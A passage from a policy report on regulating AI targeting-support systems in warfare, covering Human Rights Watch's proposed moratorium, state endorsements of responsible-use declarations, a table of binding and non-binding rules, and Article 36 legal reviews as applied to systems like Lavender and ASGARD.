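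In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch argued for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states could ensure, among other things, meaningful human control, suitable data and systems whose outputs people can explain and trace. It would clearly bar an army from attacking people because they were on Lavender's list. Its effect on image recognition is less clear, since a program that marks a missile launcher in a photograph might be the basis for an attack or only one piece of evidence.

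Human Rights Watch also makes a legal argument that does not depend on a moratorium. It says an army that runs short of time because it chose a faster way of selecting targets cannot use that shortage as an excuse for skipping feasible precautions. This is persuasive when the target is a building that has been on file for years, but less so when it is a rocket crew about to fire, because the enemy then sets the deadline.

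Major military powers have shown little sign of wanting a moratorium. Human Rights Watch points to national strategies in the United States, Britain, France and Canada that promote military AI. The British government presented ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and help double the army's lethality. China and Russia have publicly demonstrated drone swarms, which shows their interest in military AI but not their position on decision-support systems.

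States have been more willing to endorse general principles. By October 2024, nearly 60 had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department published in 2023. According to Kahn and colleagues, it urges states to train users to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias. That is sensible, but an army could train every analyst and still reward them for approving more targets. Human Rights Watch argues that the language of "responsibility" in such declarations is too abstract and may obscure duties that states already have.

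| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Yes, by treaty or custom | Yes, whenever an army uses them to plan an attack |
| US laws on civilian casualty policy and the protection centre | Yes, on the Pentagon | Only indirectly |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Yes, within the department, which can change it | Mostly not |
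| 2027 defence bill | Only if enacted | Yes, in the House committee's text |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Geneva exchanges of June 2026 | No | Yes, as a subject for discussion |
| A supplier's conditions | Only if the customer agrees to them | Depends on the contract |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires the treaty's parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Such a review could expose a bad objective before anyone uses the software. A thorough review of a scoring system would examine what its labels mean, who can change the threshold and how changing it affects the error rate. But lawyers could dispute whether a program that only produces a list is a means or method of warfare. An army that regards its software as "simply a database", as the IDF described Lavender, may conclude that no review is required.
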